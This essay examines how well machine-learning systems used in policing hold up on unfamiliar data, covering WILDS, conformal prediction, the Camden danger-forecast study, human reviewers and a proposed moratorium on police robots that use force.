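The best-known collection of tests for how models handle data unlike their training data is WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. In one of its ten datasets, models learned to recognise tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. They correctly classified 93% of new slides from the same hospitals but only 70% of slides from a hospital left out of training. The researchers tried three training methods designed to cope with such changes. One makes a model's internal representation of slides similar across hospitals, one favours patterns that predict equally well in each hospital, and one gives extra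 weight to whichever hospital has the highest error. Models trained with these methods scored between 60% and 68% at the new hospital, no better than with ordinary training.

WILDS is now old, and models that start from larger image collections do better on several of its datasets. The disappointing result for special training methods has held up better, but researchers disagree about what it means. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks are a poor test of such methods. In most of them, models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data. This suggests that the shortcuts still work in the new setting, in which case the benchmarks can't show the value of a method that removes them. If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, ordinary training may look better on benchmarks than it would in a city where a shortcut stops working.

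WILDS also tried New York's stop-and-frisk records but left them out of the main benchmark because it found no loss of accuracy clearly caused by the shift. Police data can therefore differ between places without that difference making a model less accurate. A held-out test can also miss a serious failure if the data from every place has the same gap, such as files that never include deaf people.

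CNA, an American research organisation, builds a separate model for each police agency to predict which incidents will endanger officers, rather than moving one model between cities. This reduces the mismatch between places, but it gives each model fewer cases to learn from and doesn't address changes over time. A department would still need to test its model on data from a later year, especially after a change in the law or in officers' training.

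### Systems that decline to answer

If developers cannot collect every kind of case, a system might still detect unfamiliar ones and pass them to a person. The simplest way is to set a minimum confidence, such as 90%, below which the system gives no answer. This works when the model assigns low confidence to its wrong answers, but networks often assign high confidence to their answers on unfamiliar inputs. More elaborate systems learn to defer to people on cases that people judge better. De-Arteaga and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that selective labels make this difficult, because where the right answers are missing, a developer cannot tell whether the person or the model is more accurate.

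*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will include the right answer. Suppose a developer wants the sets to be right 75% of the time and has 99 cases with known answers that the model did not train on. The developer notes the probability that the model assigned to the right answer in each case, and uses the 75th highest as the cut-off. For a new case, the system returns every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off. If it returns both "threat" and "no threat", the result means "can't tell".

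The guarantee follows from ranking the cases by the probability the model gives to each one's right answer. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 75% chance of being in the top 75 and so reaching the cut-off. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model will return "can't tell" very often.

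But the argument fails if the new case is unlike the old ones. Suppose a developer chooses 90% coverage, and everyone who ignored commands in the known cases was pointing a weapon. The model gives an unarmed deaf person a 97% probability of "threat" and a 3% probability of "no threat". With a cut-off of 20%, the system returns only "threat". Among 1,000 new encounters, the sets include the right answer for 855 of the 950 that resemble the old ones (90%) and for none of the 50 that involve unarmed deaf people. Overall coverage falls to 85.5%, and the system doesn't return "can't tell" for any of those 50.

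Adding deaf people to the known cases in the right proportion would restore the 90% overall, but the system could reach that figure by being right about 95% of everyone else and wrong about every deaf person. A developer could set a separate cut-off for deaf people, but only if the records show who is deaf.

### Forecasts of danger to officers

Researchers applied conformal prediction to 309,490 calls to police in Camden, New Jersey, from 2015 to 2019, because they wanted to warn officers of danger before the officers arrived. A call counted as high risk if an officer was injured, a suspect resisted, fled or had a weapon, or the crime was still in progress. Fewer than 1% of all calls were high risk, so a model could be over 99% accurate by never giving a warning. They therefore focused on narrower groups, such as calls that mentioned guns, and treated a missed danger as ten times as bad as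 a false alarm.

The confusion table for weapons calls, which compares forecasts with outcomes, suggests that the model had learned very little. Of 972 test calls, 162 were high risk. The model flagged 633 calls and caught 109 of the high-risk ones, but choosing 633 calls at random would have caught about 106. About 17% of flagged calls were high risk, compared with 16% of unflagged calls. Most of the model's forecasts depended on how many emergency calls had come from the same part of the city in the past 30 days, so officers going to busy neighbourhoods would often have received a warning that contained almost no information about the particular call.

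The researchers then made conformal forecasts for 100 calls, with coverage set at 75%. The system returned "high risk" for 26, "low risk" for 24 and "can't tell" for 50. They expected about three-quarters of the definite forecasts to be right, but the coverage guarantee does not ensure this, because a "can't tell" forecast contains both answers and always counts as correct. With 50 of those, the system could reach 75 out of 100 by getting only 25 of the 50 definite forecasts right, the same accuracy as tossing a coin.

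The criminologist Andrew Wheeler writes that a developer can use conformal sets to control what share of dangerous calls the system catches, but not what share of its warnings are correct (2024, *conformal sets and setting recall*). Officers who receive a warning need to know how likely it is to be correct.

The Camden researchers called their work a demonstration of concept and did not claim it was ready for use. They assumed that the order of the calls did not matter and split them at random, so their test could not show whether the forecasts would remain reliable in later years. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021), which set out the version of the method they used, warns that such results are "only as good as the exchangeable data available", meaning data in which old and new cases are interchangeable.

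Cunningham, Bauer and colleagues (2024) reported that a similar model for four police agencies identified about half of the calls in which officers were injured. This result is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless calls the model also flagged. They warned that the model would reproduce biases in how officers report injuries and respond to calls, and could label a safe situation as dangerous.

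### Human reviewers

Evidence is mixed on whether people catch a model's errors on unfamiliar cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin in which people relied too heavily on a model's advice when cases were unlike its training data. This is worrying because a human check would be most useful in those cases.

Workers at the Allegheny hotline did better. A technical fault gave some calls the wrong risk scores, and a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could do this partly because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. Someone who checks a gun alert may see only the image that the software misclassified. Reviewers at Kenwood still recognised the mistake, but the principal missed their message.

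An officer at the scene can also act as a check, but the warning may influence them. In a 2020 experiment by Paul Taylor, officers responded to a simulated call in which a person pulled out a phone. Of the officers who had heard that the person seemed to be talking on a phone, 6% shot by mistake, compared with 62% of those who had heard that the person might be holding a gun. However, a 2022 replication by Potts and colleagues in virtual reality found no overall effect, so the size of the problem is unclear. Until there is better evidence, a department would be wise to tell officers what someone saw and how uncertain it is, instead of just "gun".

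### A moratorium on robots that use force

Police could also decide not to use a system at all. The Policing Project proposes a moratorium under which police agencies could not arm robots for use against people, use them in ways reasonably likely to injure someone, or use them to physically threaten anyone. It would cover lethal and less-lethal force, whether software or a human operator made the decision, so it would have prohibited the use of the bomb robot in Dallas.

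The Policing Project gives two reasons. The first is that police lack effective oversight and various legal protections shield them from liability, so too little deters misuse. The second is that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people and their rights. Opponents of such robots add that officers may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them, and that the weapons could misfire or hackers could take control of them. Better training data would not address most of these objections, since they apply equally to a robot that a person controls.

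Supporters of armed robots usually point to an active shooter, where people could die while waiting for officers to get close. They can also argue that a robot with an irritant or a Taser would let officers keep their distance and avoid using their guns. The active-shooter argument is serious but applies to few incidents, while the argument for less-lethal robots could apply far more often. Nobody has the data to say how officers would use less-lethal robots in practice. If the robots replaced gunfire, a moratorium would lead to more deaths, but if officers used them where they would otherwise have talked to someone, total force could rise.

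One version of the proposal would end the moratorium once a task force had studied the question. The task force would compare existing products, set standards for safety and accuracy, consult the communities most likely to encounter the robots, and propose changes to the law, including an end to immunity for reckless or negligent use. This partly answers the objection that a ban would last forever. However, the moratorium would prevent real encounters, so the task force would have little evidence from them. It could still study simulations and experience from other countries.

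The Policing Project argues that regulation could also benefit supporters of armed robots. If an unregulated robot injured someone, the public might turn against all police robots, including those used for search and rescue. But the proposal applies to police agencies, so it might not cover a private company's drones in a school. It would also not cover gun detectors and danger forecasts, because they warn an officer, who decides whether to use force.
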